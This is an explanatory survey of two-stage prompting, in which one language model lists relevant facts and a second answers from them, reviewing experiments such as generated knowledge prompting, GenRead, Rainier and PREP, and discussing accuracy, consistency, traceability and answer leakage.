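# Two-stage prompting: one model lists the facts, a second model answers from them

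## What two-stage prompting is and what reliability means here

Two-stage prompting uses two language model calls to answer a question. The first produces a list of relevant facts, and the second produces the answer with that list in its prompt. Researchers have tried the method since at least 2021 on commonsense puzzles, trivia, school science and business documents, mostly hoping to get more reliable answers. Whether the answers are more reliable depends on how the two calls are combined and on what "reliable" means.

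In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini-2.5-Flash, a Google model from 2025, who the tenth king of Nepal was. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, the model wrongly answered "Jitari Malla". When they added a list of facts about Nepal's kings to the question, with reasoning still off, it correctly answered Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev. The list named the first nine kings, but the researchers had removed the statement that named the tenth. When they replaced the facts with meaningless filler, the model named the seventh king. The first stage was slightly indirect here, since the facts came from a reasoning trace that the model had written on an earlier run, but the second stage was the ordinary one.

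A prompt is the text that a person or a program sends to a model. The context is all the text the model can draw on while it writes, including the part of the response it has already written. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to a working memory and distinguishes it from the training data. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it continues a given text. A model can have a fact in its weights and still fail to give it when asked directly. That is evidently what happened with the tenth king, and *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) found that this failure is common. An instance is a conversation with a model that starts with nothing in its context from any earlier conversation. If two instances run on the same weights, they share everything the model learned in training but nothing that either has written since.

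Chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes out before its answer, within one call. Many recent models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, do this by default, and the amount of reasoning is usually measured in thinking tokens, the words or word-pieces it contains. A chain of thought may consist largely of facts. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) used two prompts for factual questions. One asked for a single concise answer, and the other told the model to think step by step, recall the relevant knowledge and avoid "jumping to a premature answer". The second prompt asks for much the same material as a fact list contains.

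In a single call, the facts share a context with everything else the model wrote before answering, and Gekhman and colleagues found that reasoning traces also contain candidate answers and plans for searches. In a two-stage pipeline, the listing model writes a set of statements, called the fact list, and the answering model receives the list and gives the answer in a second call. Nothing else the listing model wrote is passed on. Between the calls, a person or a program can remove a false statement, compare the list with a source or send it to a different model. However, anything the listing model leaves out is lost unless the second call supplies it again. Either call may include a chain of thought, so a pipeline can use both methods at once.

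### Three design choices

The listing model can take facts from a text or recall them, which means writing them from what it learned in training, with no source in front of it. *Generated Knowledge Prompting for Commonsense Reasoning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of recalled facts from models long since superseded. When asked whether part of golf is trying to get a higher point total than others, the answering model output "yes" with a score of 1.00. With the generated sentence "The player with the lowest score wins" in front of the question, it output "no", also with a score of 1.00.

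Extracted facts come from a text given to the listing model. In *Toward Epistemic Stability*, Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 extract the facts from a long request for a software project plan and then write the plan from those facts. A checker can compare an extracted fact with its source line by line, but must look elsewhere to check a recalled fact, which has no source text. An unsupported fact is a listed statement that the source does not contain or that no reliable evidence confirms. An omission is a fact that the answer needs but the list leaves out. Error propagation occurs when an error in the first stage causes an error in the final answer.

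The two calls can go to the same model or to different models. *Language Models Benefit from Preparation with Elicited Knowledge* (Yu, An and Schubert, 2024) presents PREP, which uses two instances of one model. Liu and colleagues mostly used GPT-3 to write the facts and a T5-family model to answer. *Generate rather than Retrieve* (Yu, Iter and colleagues, 2022) presents GenRead, in which the first model writes a background document instead of a list. The paper tests GenRead both with the same large model answering and with a small model trained to answer. Two instances of one model have the same gaps and mistaken associations, so the second is probably a weak check on the first. A different model may fill some of those gaps, but it may also add its own errors.

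The last choice is what the answering model sees besides the fact list. In a facts-added design it also sees everything the listing model saw, while in a facts-only design it doesn't see the original source or the full request. *Selection-Inference* (2022) uses a facts-only design, in which one module picks statements from a supplied text and a second module receives only those statements and writes down what follows from them. Freeman and colleagues built one version of each design, first passing on only the extracted facts and later adding the original request as a checklist.

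| Pipeline | Facts | Models | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated knowledge prompting, Liu and colleagues | recalled | mostly different | facts-added |
| GenRead, Yu and colleagues | recalled, as a document | same or different | facts-added |
| PREP, Yu and colleagues | recalled | same | facts-added |
| The Nepal experiment, Gekhman and colleagues | recalled, from a reasoning trace | same | facts-added |
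| *Selection-Inference* | extracted | same | facts-only |
| First version, Freeman and colleagues | extracted | same | facts-only |
| Second version, Freeman and colleagues | extracted | same | facts-added |

None of these pairs combined recalled facts with a facts-only design. There is little reason to do so, since a short question adds very little to the second model's prompt. There is more reason to leave out a long source, but doing so also loses more if the list is incomplete.

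### Notation

Write q for the question, F for the fact list and a for the answer. Where the request includes a source text, q stands for the whole request, source and all. The listing model writes the list F with probability p(F|q), and the answering model, given both q and F, answers a with probability p(a|q,F). The probability that the whole pipeline answers a is then

p(a|q) = Σ_F p(F|q) × p(a|q,F)

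The probability that the pipeline gives the answer a is the sum, over every list the first stage might write, of the chance of that list times the chance that it leads to a. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the listing model writes a sound list 80 per cent of the time and a list containing a false fact the other 20 per cent. The answering model is right 90 per cent of the time with a sound list and 30 per cent with a flawed one. The pipeline is then right 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78 of the time. If the answering model is right 80 per cent of the time when asked directly, the pipeline lowers accuracy on average, even though a sound list raises it.

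*Language Model Cascades* (Dohan, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives this sum for chain of thought, with the model's written-out thought in place of F. The same sum therefore describes both one call and two. Using a second call makes it possible to change one factor without changing the other, for example by swapping the answering model or editing F.

Nobody computes the sum in practice, because there are too many possible lists. As Dohan and colleagues describe, the usual shortcut is to find one highly probable text and use it in place of all of them; another is to sample several and keep the most common answer. A pipeline that samples a single list may produce a different F on another run, and therefore a different a, even if the answering model always gives the same answer for a given list.

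When the answering model does not see q, the second factor loses its q:

p(a|q) = Σ_F p(F|q) × p(a|F)

The question can now influence the answer only through the list. In *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, Creswell and Shanahan (2022) withheld the question from the model that draws inferences so that it could not "cheat" by jumping from question to answer. One of their examples asks how best to reduce air traffic congestion at a busy airport. The first model selects two statements from a supplied text, that a runway is a kind of pathway for airplanes and that airports have runways. The second model sees only those statements and infers that an airport runway is a kind of pathway for airplanes. In another round, the first model selects the statement that congestion usually falls as pathways increase, and the second concludes that congestion usually falls as runways increase.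 A final model call matches that conclusion to one of the multiple-choice options without seeing the question.

Under this second formula, two requests that produce the same list must produce the same distribution of answers, however different the requests were. This makes omissions from the list dangerous, although the second model can fill a gap from its weights, as it did for the tenth king of Nepal. Pipelines that pass on the bare question but withhold the source text also count as facts-only, because the second model can't check the source for anything the list left out.

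### Three meanings of reliability

Most experiments report accuracy, the share of answers that are correct, but accuracy alone leaves out a lot.

A system is consistent if it gives the same answer when a question is rerun or reworded. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure these two cases separately in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. For reruns, they repeat a task several times, take the share of runs that succeed, p̂, and score the task (2p̂ − 1)². Five successes in five runs score 1, and three in five score 0.04. Five failures in five also score 1, because a system that always fails is predictable. The score is 1 even if the five wrong answers are all different, so for question answering it would also help to know how often the answers agree. For rewordings, they divide accuracy on paraphrased instructions by accuracy on the originals and cap the result at 1.

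They applied these measures to 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, working as agents that carry out tasks with tools. Accuracy had risen greatly over the period, but consistency across runs remained low, and many models still handled poorly rewordings as slight as "end my plan" for "cancel my subscription". The review *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) also says that average accuracy does not capture consistency or robustness to paraphrase.

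Traceability is whether a person can follow the answer back to its grounds. Freeman and colleagues propose a yes-or-no test of whether an expert in the field could trace the output's key claims to the context supplied or to independently verifiable facts. Faithfulness is a related but different property, the degree to which the answer depends on the facts or reasoning shown. An answer can agree with every line of a fact list without depending on it, and a reader who has only the list and the answer cannot tell whether the answer depends on the list.

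A system can gain one of these and not the others. In a sample from the PREP paper, the question is whether a doorstop or a contact lens is less likely to share a material with a magnifying glass. Asked directly, Phi-3, a 2024 model, chose the doorstop, which is wrong according to the answer key. Given a fact list, it chose the contact lens, the keyed answer. But the list says that magnifying glasses are typically plastic or glass, contact lenses are usually plastic, and doorstops are often rubber, metal, wood or stone, so the doorstop is the better choice. The answering model chose the contact lens by using a later item about hydrogel and silicone and ignoring the plastic. The answer became accurate, but anyone who tried to trace it to the list would have thought it was a mistake.

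Responses can also be consistent without being accurate. Freeman and colleagues tried another method, which reruns a prompt until two successive responses are similar enough, but they point out that the responses can match because both leave out the same thing.

In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), Radhakrishnan and colleagues at Anthropic compared ordinary chain of thought with a method that splits a question into subquestions, answers each in a separate context and then combines the answers. They tested a relative of Claude 1.3 on 1,200 multiple-choice questions. Splitting the question made the final answer depend more on the written reasoning. A measure of how much the answer changed when the researchers planted mistakes in that reasoning rose from 9.6 to 33.6, while accuracy fell from 86.0 to 81.8 per cent.

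People expected the split to help because a narrower task leaves less to go wrong and a visible intermediate output makes errors easier to find. Anthropic's advice on chaining prompts and Google Cloud's *Break down complex tasks into simpler prompts* both recommend smaller, linked prompts for roughly these reasons. People also hoped that a model told to list facts and not to answer yet would be less likely to settle on an answer first and then find facts to fit it.

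## How the first model produces its facts

Most later methods change one part of generated knowledge prompting. In that method, Liu and colleagues wrote a prompt for the listing model by hand for each set of test questions. The prompt opened with an instruction such as "Generate some numerical facts about objects", gave five example questions with a helpful statement after each, and left a slot for the new question. One example asked how many wings penguins have, and its statement was "Birds have two wings. Penguin is a kind of bird." The statements had to make a question easier to reason about without answering it, so "Penguins have two wings" would have been a poor example.

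The procedure then has four steps:

1. Put the new question q into the slot and sample M statements from p(k|q), where k is a single statement. M was 20 for three of the four datasets and 5 for the other. Discard repeats and blanks.
2. Put each statement in front of the question on its own, which gives the prompts q₁ to q_M. Keep the bare question as q₀.
3. Give each prompt to the answering model and record the probability it assigns to every answer option.
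4. Choose the option with the highest single probability under any of the prompts.

As a formula, the chosen answer is

â = argmax_a max_{0≤m≤M} p(a|q_m)

The sum in the previous section included every possible list, but here the pipeline takes its answer from the single prompt that gives any option the highest probability. For a question about how many shells clams have, the answering model gave "no" a probability of 0.37 and "two" only 0.18 when it saw the question alone. With "Clams have a bivalve shell" in front of the question, it gave "two" a probability of 0.89. No other prompt gave any option a higher probability, so the pipeline answered "two".

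The answering model therefore never sees the twenty statements together. Its answer comes from whichever prompt makes it most confident, and that prompt contains either one statement or the question alone. This makes it easy to find the statement that decided the answer, but that statement may be false. Liu and colleagues also tried adding or multiplying the probabilities across prompts. On development questions from QASC, a school science dataset, taking the maximum scored 58.32 per cent, adding 56.26 and multiplying 55.94, against 48.16 with no statements.

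GPT-3 wrote the statements. The answering models were T5 without further training and two versions of T5 trained further for such tasks, UnifiedQA and Unicorn.

| Questions | Answering model | Accuracy without facts (%) | With facts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NumerSense: a missing number in an everyday statement | T5 | 64.05 | 72.47 |
| CommonsenseQA: everyday situations, five options | T5 | 39.89 | 47.26 |
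| CommonsenseQA | UnifiedQA | 85.18 | 85.34 |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0: true or false | Unicorn | 70.2 | 73.03 |
| QASC: school science, eight options | T5 | 44.89 | 55.00 |
| QASC | UnifiedQA | 76.74 | 80.33 |

These were strong results in 2021, and three of them set records, but every model in the table is now obsolete. Even then, the gains were smaller when the answering model had been trained for the task. On CommonsenseQA, UnifiedQA gained 0.16 points from the facts and 0.24 points from random sentences, so the facts themselves evidently didn't help.

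### Instructions, passages and recitation

Later models could list facts without the examples. In *Unleashing the potential of prompt engineering for large language models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) told GPT-4 what to list. They first asked it directly whether a tank or a car is more likely to pass through an infinitely wide entrance, and it replied that neither was. They then asked it for two analyses of the vehicles' sizes and three factors that decide whether an object can get through, and pasted the result above the question. GPT-4 now discussed the height of the entrance, but it still concluded that both would pass easily. The example illustrates the method but doesn't measure how well it works, and the researchers had already done much of the thinking by choosing what to ask for.

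Reasoning models now usually write out such facts unprompted. *Beyond Reasoning* uses reinforcement learning (training that rewards good outputs) to improve recall when the model writes no reasoning.

GenRead uses a whole passage instead of single statements. Yu and colleagues told InstructGPT, a successor of GPT-3, to "Generate a background document to answer the given question", and gave the document back to the same model with the question, adding no new information. The share of answers that matched an accepted answer rose from 20.9 to 28.0 per cent on Natural Questions, which consists of real Google queries, from 18.6 to 24.6 on WebQ and from 57.5 to 59.0 on TriviaQA. With text from a Google search in place of the generated passage, the scores were 28.8, 20.4 and 58.8, so the model's own passage was about as useful as the search text or more useful.

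Sampling several passages from one prompt worked less well at first because the samples tend to contain the same material. Yu and colleagues therefore sorted example passages into clusters and built each prompt from a different cluster. With ten passages per question and a smaller answering model trained to read them, this method raised the average score over the three datasets from 54.9 to 57.1 per cent. The same kind of answering model scored 55.7 per cent with ten passages retrieved from Wikipedia.

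In *Recitation-Augmented Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2022) had the model write a passage from memory before answering. Their prompt pairs example questions with passages, mostly from Wikipedia, and the model writes a similar passage for the new question. It writes twenty passages and answers once from each, and a majority vote picks the final answer. On Natural Questions, the score of Google's PaLM rose from 25.76 with a direct prompt to 28.70 with recitation, and that of OpenAI's Codex rose from 31.45 to 35.84. Some of that gain may come from the vote, because the direct prompt answered only once. HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from more than one article, offers a better comparison because chain of thought also used twenty samples and a vote on that test. PaLM scored 20.51 when it answered directly, 23.73 with chain of thought and 26.46 with recitation.

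Most of the remaining errors came from the recited passages and the vote. Sun and colleagues classified the errors of UL2, another Google model, on TriviaQA. For 21 per cent of the questions, none of the twenty passages contained the right answer. For another 20 per cent, the model gave the right answer at least once, but a wrong answer won the vote. For only 6 per cent, a passage contained the answer but the model never extracted it. UL2 could use good facts when it had them. On Natural Questions, it scored 14.16 with its own recitations and 41.02 with the correct Wikipedia passage.

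A more recent form of recitation returns to a single call. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SSRL*, trained models to write a search query, write the "search results" themselves, and then answer. Averaged over six question-answering datasets, Llama-3.1-8B scored 25.0 with ordinary chain of thought and 43.1 after this training. But the same model scored 38.6 after similar training with ordinary reasoning, so most of the improvement came from the training and perhaps 4.5 points from the self-written results. The models did worse when a separate prompt supplied the information for each query than when they made repeated single-call attempts with the same number of tokens.

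Real search results often worked even better. When Fan and colleagues substituted them for up to three of the self-written ones, Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 30.2 to 47.9, although Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 43.1 to 35.5. *Search-E1* (2026) describes how early systems fetched documents before answering or followed a prompted routine, whereas newer training teaches the model when and how to search. For questions that require looking something up, models with search tools have mostly replaced recited passages.

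### Training the listing model

None of the 2021 and 2022 prompts gives the listing model feedback on whether its facts were useful. Liu, Hallinan and colleagues (2022) added that feedback when training *Rainier*, a small listing model with 0.77 billion weights. They first trained it to imitate statements from a 13-billion-weight version of GPT-3, then used reinforcement learning with a separate answering model that stayed fixed.

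The reward depends on the answering model's margin, which is its score for the correct option minus its score for the best wrong option. Write d(q) for the margin with the bare question and d(q,k) for the margin with statement k in front. The reward is

r = ½ [tanh d(q,k) − tanh d(q)]

The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. If a statement moves the margin from −2 to 2, a wrong answer becomes a right one and the reward is about 0.96. If a statement moves the margin from 2 to −2, the reward is about −0.96. A separate penalty keeps Rainier's output readable by keeping it close to the statements Rainier learned to imitate.

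On five datasets that Rainier had trained on, its statements raised the answering model's average from 55.07 to 60.36 per cent, slightly above the 59.54 reached with statements from the much larger GPT-3. On four datasets it had not trained on, Rainier's statements raised the average from 39.59 to 41.53, while GPT-3's raised it to 45.00. Without the imitation stage, the answering model scored slightly lower with the trained model's statements than with none. The reward does not check whether a statement is true, and human judges rated 64 per cent of a sample as factually correct.

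### Which model should list, and how many facts

In early experiments, the method helped most when the listing model was strong and the answering model was weak. On NumerSense, statements from the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, raised T5's accuracy by 10.5 points. Statements from a version with 6.7 billion weights raised it by 5.0 points, and those from versions with 1.3 billion or fewer made no significant difference. Smaller answering models gained more than larger ones, though Liu and colleagues found that GPT-3 still gained 9.0 points from its own statements. Rainier also helped most when the answering model was weak but still somewhat capable.

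Recent work has tried the reverse, using a small model to advise a stronger one, partly because people can train small open models but can only send prompts to most of the strongest ones. *How to Train Your Advisor* (Asawa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trained the small model by rewarding it according to the final result, much as with Rainier. The advice can include instructions as well as facts. One task was to translate into English from Kalamang, a language with very little written material, and translations were scored from 0 to 100 by similarity to a reference translation. GPT-4o mini scored 33.1 alone, 33.2 with an untrained adviser and 45.8 with a trained one. With the same trained adviser, GPT-5's score rose only from 46.2 to 47.8, because GPT-5 could already do most of what the adviser had learned to help with.

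A poor adviser can also lower accuracy. On a tax calculation task, GPT-4.1 mini was right 64.8 per cent of the time alone, 52.0 per cent with an untrained adviser and 76.8 per cent with a trained one. The adviser in this task commented on a first attempt, which made it more like a reviewer than a listing model. On a mathematics benchmark where GPT-4o mini was already strong, even a trained adviser gave no significant gain. A small listing model therefore seems worth adding to a strong answering model only if training has given it something the stronger model lacks.

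Sampling more statements makes it more likely that the right fact appears, but the pipeline still has to identify it. On QASC, accuracy rose with the number of sampled statements up to 20 and then fell, perhaps because the extra ones were noisier. Sun and colleagues found that more recitations tended to help, up to the 20 they tried. Fan and colleagues took up to 1,024 samples per question, by which point Llama-3.1-8B had produced at least one correct answer for 87.2 per cent of the questions in Bamboogle, a set that requires combining facts. But across their datasets, majority voting improved only slightly with more samples.

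These experiments all vary the number of separate samples, not the length of a single list, so a user can't tell from them whether to ask for five facts or twenty. *ListQA* (2026) tests lists directly, with 34 models. It scores factual accuracy separately from format because a model can produce a tidy list with wrong or missing items. It doesn't measure the answers that a second model would give using those lists.

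### Answer leakage

A model told to list facts can still work out an answer first. Answer leakage happens when that answer shapes the list. The model may state the answer as if it were a fact, or include only facts that favour it. This does little harm to accuracy when the answer is right, but when it is wrong, the second model receives one-sided evidence with no sign that anything is missing, and its answer is no longer independent of the first model's.

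For simple questions, the most useful fact is often the answer itself. Asked which city Zeus was the patron god of, InstructGPT began its passage by restating the question as a statement, with Olympia as the answer. Yu and colleagues rate passages by whether they contain an accepted answer, so they would count this as a success. Rainier is given the answer options with the question, and its reward favours anything that moves the answering model towards the correct option. For a riddle about something that causes bad breath and frightens blood-suckers, with garlic among the options, it wrote "Garlic is a strong-smelling food." The statement is true, but it would be an odd choice unless the model had already picked garlic as the answer.

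Some of the gain from a fact list could therefore come from the first model passing on its answer. To examine this, Liu and colleagues had GPT-3 write twenty direct answers instead of twenty facts and gave those to the answering model. On NumerSense's development questions, T5 scored 67.5 per cent alone, 73.0 with the answers and 78.0 with the facts, so the answers alone produced about half the gain. On CommonsenseQA, T5 did better with the answers (51.84) than with the facts (47.26). For answering models with further training, however, the answers slightly lowered accuracy on every dataset while the facts raised it, so leaked answers can't fully explain the gain in those models.

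The simplest remedy is to forbid the listing model to answer. Liu and colleagues set this rule for their own examples, but one of the five for NumerSense breaks it. The question is how many feet there are in a yard, and the statement is "A yard is three feet." Even when the model follows the rule, an unstated answer can still influence which facts it lists.

For multiple-choice questions, generated knowledge prompting hides the answer options from the first model, so it can't pick one and argue for it. But without the options to show which distinctions matter, the model may write true statements that fit several options equally well.

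The third remedy is to filter the list before the second call. The experiment on Nepal's kings showed that a list can help even after the answer is removed, but the researchers knew which name to delete. A user who doesn't know the answer would have to remove every statement that mentions a possible answer, including some facts the question needs. Filtering also can't add facts that a one-sided listing model left out. None of these papers compares the remedies.

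Better evidence comes from a related task, where the researchers could hide the answer completely. In *LLMs can Find Mathematical Reasoning Mistakes by Pedagogical Chain-of-Thought* (2024), Jiang, Peng and colleagues had GPT-4 check worked solutions for mistakes, one step at a time. In the first call, GPT-4 was given the problem and the earlier steps, and listed the concepts, analysis and calculations that the next step should contain. In the second call, it received the actual step, compared it with the list and judged it. The one-stage version combined the two prompts, so GPT-4 had the step in its input while it prepared its analysis. The test set had 300 multi-step arithmetic solutions from BIG-Bench Mistake and 300 solutions to harder competition problems from PRM800K.

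| Measure (%) | BIG-Bench Mistake, two-stage | BIG-Bench Mistake, one-stage | PRM800K, two-stage | PRM800K, one-stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at locating the first mistake | 83.00 | 74.33 | 45.33 | 35.00 |
| Accuracy at judging whole solutions right or wrong | 89.33 | 81.00 | 79.33 | 61.00 |
| Share of the solutions GPT-4 passed that were correct | 81.25 | 53.33 | 61.39 | 38.41 |
| Share of the flawed solutions that GPT-4 caught | 96.22 | 85.29 | 81.86 | 60.47 |

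GPT-4 caught 176 of 215 flawed solutions from PRM800K when the step being checked was hidden during the first stage, and 130 when it was visible. Jiang and colleagues use the term "lazy LLMs" for GPT-4's tendency to go along with a visible step instead of working out independently what should come next.

That is a large difference, but the one-stage version both revealed the step early and put all the work into one longer prompt, and the longer prompt may have lowered accuracy by itself. A version with two calls and the step visible in both would have separated the effects. The result is also from GPT-4, a model several generations old. The researchers could hide the step from the listing model only because it came from outside the model, so the same method can't hide an answer that the model works out for itself.

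## The PREP experiment, which compared two model instances with one

The GPT-4 mistake-finding test compared one combined prompt with two separate calls, so it couldn't show which of the changes mattered. Yu, An and Schubert tested the steps in between for fact lists. They asked three models to list facts and answer within a single message, over two messages in one conversation, and in two separate conversations. They call the last version, which uses two model instances, PREP. They also asked the questions without a fact list.

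### Prompts, questions and models

The listing model receives the question with instructions to "list specific facts that seem most relevant to answering the question" and to write only the list, without answering. A person or a script then opens a new conversation and pastes in the list, introducing it as facts relevant to the question that follows. The question is followed by an instruction to consider it "based on common sense and the information" and to finish with a phrase such as "my answer is a)". Nothing in the new conversation indicates that a model wrote the list. The wording stays almost the same for every topic, whereas generated knowledge prompting needs new handwritten examples for each dataset.

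Yu, An and Schubert developed the method on 100 questions about shared materials. Each question names an object and asks which of two other objects is less likely to share a material with it. To answer, a model has to recall the parts of all three objects and what those parts are made of, then compare the materials. The researchers then tested the method on 500 questions from each of three public datasets: CommonsenseQA, StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that need several unstated steps) and OpenBookQA (elementary science). The public datasets are the fairer test because the researchers had not developed the prompts on them.

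The experiment used Microsoft's Phi-3 and Cohere's Aya 23 and Command-R. All three date from the first half of 2024, ran on a single graphics card, and have long been superseded.

The experiment had three baselines. One gave the model only the question. The chain-of-thought baseline started the model's reply with "Let's think step by step", and plan-and-solve prompting started it with a promise to devise a plan and then carry it out.

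### How much PREP gained

The table gives each method's accuracy in per cent, averaged over the three models.

| Method | Shared materials | CommonsenseQA | StrategyQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 58.67 | 76.93 | 72.73 | 86.67 |
| Chain of thought | 65.33 | 73.20 | 72.07 | 84.53 |
| Plan-and-solve | 67.00 | 71.07 | 74.80 | 84.80 |
| List and answer in one message | 65.67 | 73.40 | 74.73 | 86.00 |
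| Two messages | 59.67 | 74.53 | 74.53 | 83.07 |
| Two messages, list copied | 64.00 | 75.20 | 74.47 | 85.27 |
| Two instances (PREP) | 67.67 | 77.67 | 76.33 | 88.33 |

PREP had the highest average on all four question sets. It beat chain of thought by 4.5, 4.3 and 3.8 points on the public datasets, but chain of thought was a weak baseline that scored lower than simply asking the question on all three, by 3.7 points on CommonsenseQA. PREP beat simply asking by only 0.7 points on CommonsenseQA, 3.6 on StrategyQA and 1.7 on OpenBookQA. On the shared-material questions, it gained 9.0 points over simply asking but almost nothing over plan-and-solve prompting, with 203 correct answers out of 300 across the three models, compared with 201 for plan-and-solve.

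Each score has a standard error, which estimates how much the score might shift by chance with a different sample of similar questions. For a single model, the standard error is 4 to 5 points on the 100 shared-material questions and 1.2 to 2.2 points on the public datasets. On the public datasets, PREP scored an average of 2.0 points higher than simply asking. The standard error of that gain is about 0.8 points, by a rough calculation that treats every score as independent. So PREP probably helped these models a little.

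The averages also hide large differences between models. The next table shows PREP's score minus the score of each of two baselines, in points.

| Questions | Baseline | Phi-3 | Aya 23 | Command-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared materials | question alone | +3.0 | +12.0 | +12.0 |
| Shared materials | chain of thought | −8.0 | +8.0 | +7.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | question alone | +0.2 | −0.4 | +2.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | chain of thought | −0.8 | +10.2 | +4.0 |
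| StrategyQA | question alone | +7.8 | +1.4 | +1.6 |
| StrategyQA | chain of thought | +11.6 | −0.8 | +2.0 |
| OpenBookQA | question alone | −2.2 | +2.8 | +4.4 |
| OpenBookQA | chain of thought | −1.0 | +10.8 | +1.6 |

On the shared-material questions, Phi-3 scored 70 per cent with PREP and 78 with chain of thought. That reversal could be due to chance, since there were only 100 questions. Much of PREP's average gain over chain of thought on CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA comes from Aya 23, which did far worse when it reasoned step by step than when it answered directly. Yu, An and Schubert acknowledge that PREP is not the best method for every model. They recommend it to people who can't test several methods on the model they use, because it was rarely far behind the best method.

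These scores come from single runs at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most probable next word. The standard errors therefore reflect uncertainty from the choice of questions but not variation between runs, and the experiment can't show whether PREP makes answers more consistent. PREP also generates more text than direct answering, and the researchers did not give the other methods the same amount of computation.

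Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison on newer models. The nearest test is *Commonsense on Demand* (Jayaweera, Yanqui and Dorr, 2025), which used 2,000 sentence pairs from the SNLI dataset. For each pair, the model must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. One call generated a commonsense fact about the pair, and a separate session classified the pair given that fact. The baseline classified the pair without the fact and added a one-sentence explanation. Averaged over five runs, the fact lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-70B from 69.5 to 65.9 per cent and raised that of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, from 76.8 to 79.2 per cent.

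The fact made both models less likely to answer "neither". On pairs where "neither" was correct, Llama's accuracy fell from 57.1 to 31.5 per cent and gpt-oss's from 95.8 to 73.9. A fact about how two sentences relate may lead a model to report a relation even when there isn't one. Both models did better on the other pairs, and for gpt-oss these gains outweighed the loss. Jayaweera and colleagues raised accuracy further by using only the facts that another model had rated as very helpful, but the rating model had been given the correct answers, so a real pipeline could not select facts this way.

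Chain of thought is probably a stronger baseline now. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four reasoning models on trivia questions they had to answer from memory. Telling them to think step by step consistently improved their scores, though only by 1.1 to 1.3 points for gpt-oss-20b.

### From one message to two instances

In three of the versions, the first message is identical. At temperature 0, the model should then write the same list each time, as it does in the paper's sample conversations. The versions differ in what happens next:

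- With two messages, the list stays in the model's own reply, and the user's second message only tells the model to consider the question.
- With the list copied, the second message also repeats the list back to the model.
- With two instances, the user sends the list and the question to a new conversation.

Splitting one message into two lowered the average score by 6.0 points on the shared-material questions and 2.9 on OpenBookQA, and changed it by about a point or less on the other two sets. Copying the list into the second message added 4.3 points on shared materials and 2.2 on OpenBookQA, but almost nothing on the other two. Moving to a new instance added another 3.7, 2.5, 1.9 and 3.1 points on the four sets, in the order of the table. The new instance scored higher in ten of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, equal in one and lower in one. On the public datasets, the average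 gain from moving to a new instance was 2.5 points, with a standard error of roughly 0.8. The evidence that a new instance beats continuing the old conversation is therefore slightly better than the evidence that PREP beats simply asking.

But a new conversation changes several things at once. The list appears once instead of twice. The question comes after the list instead of in the first message, so it is closer to where the model must answer. The new conversation also omits the instruction to write only a list and not answer. That instruction may have done some harm in the old conversation. In the two-message sample, Phi-3 responded to the second message with ten more numbered items before it gave an answer.

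Yu, An and Schubert also wrote a set of prompts that removes some of these differences, for users who already know what information the question needs. The first message asks only for the parts of the three objects and the material of each part. The listing model is never given the question, so it can't pass on an answer or choose facts to suit one. The question comes after the list both when the user copies the list and when a new instance receives it. The new instance still did better. Its average of 69.0 per cent, against 63.0, was the highest on the shared-material set. Most of the gain came from Command-R, which rose from 60 to 74 per cent, while Aya 23 rose from 68 to 71 and Phi-3 from 61 to 62.

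### A correct answer from a misread list

The paper's main example is the magnifying-glass question described earlier, in which Phi-3's fact list supports the doorstop but the correct answer in the key is the contact lens. With the list copied into the same conversation, Phi-3 read it strictly, noting that contact lenses and magnifying glasses could both be plastic. It chose the doorstop and was marked wrong. With PREP, it received the same five items, overlooked the item about contact lenses being plastic, and chose the contact lens, which was marked correct.

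The answer key is still defensible. Magnifying glasses usually have a handle or frame, often of metal or wood, and many doorstops are made of the same materials. The list omits this. Two of Phi-3's other replies included the frame, but none included its material. PREP reached the keyed answer without the fact that justifies it, which a better list would have contained.

Another sample, from StrategyQA, asks whether cactus fruit is an important menu item for a restaurant inspired by Cuauhtémoc. Under chain of thought, Phi-3 correctly identified Cuauhtémoc as an Aztec emperor, discussed what kind of restaurant it might be, and concluded that the answer depends. PREP's list treated Cuauhtémoc as a place, with local produce and customers who might like to try it, but the answering model still said yes, which StrategyQA marks as correct. Yu, An and Schubert present this as an improvement in confidence.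 Some of PREP's gain may come from such cases, in which the list leads the model to commit to an answer without giving it better information.

Both examples are from the weakest of the three models, on two of the public datasets, and two examples are too few to show how common the problem is. Yu, An and Schubert did not measure how many of the listed facts were true or how often the answer followed from them, so their accuracy scores show whether the pipeline works on these questions, but not whether good facts are the reason.

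### Whether facts carry more weight when the user supplies them

Yu, An and Schubert think the second instance helps because the facts appear to come from the user. Training teaches a chat model to act on what the user sends, so it treats a list in the user's message as part of the task and gives it more weight than a list in its own earlier reply. They also suggest that repeating the list in one conversation is harmful, which would explain why copying it was less effective than starting again.

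The suggestion that repetition does harm looks doubtful. In the PREP experiment, copying the list raised the average on three of the four sets and left the fourth almost unchanged. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) repeated the whole prompt for several popular models, with reasoning switched off. The repeated prompt did better in 47 of 70 tests and worse in none. Because that experiment also repeated the question, it doesn't rule out some harm from repeating a list alone.

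*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) put identical errors in either the user's message or the model's own reply and measured how often the model still reached the right answer. Across 14 open models without built-in reasoning, the success rate was on average 64.5 per cent lower, in relative terms, when the error was in the model's own reply. In one example, a model corrected a user's statement that 1 + 1 is 3, but ended its reply without correcting the same statement when it appeared in its own turn.

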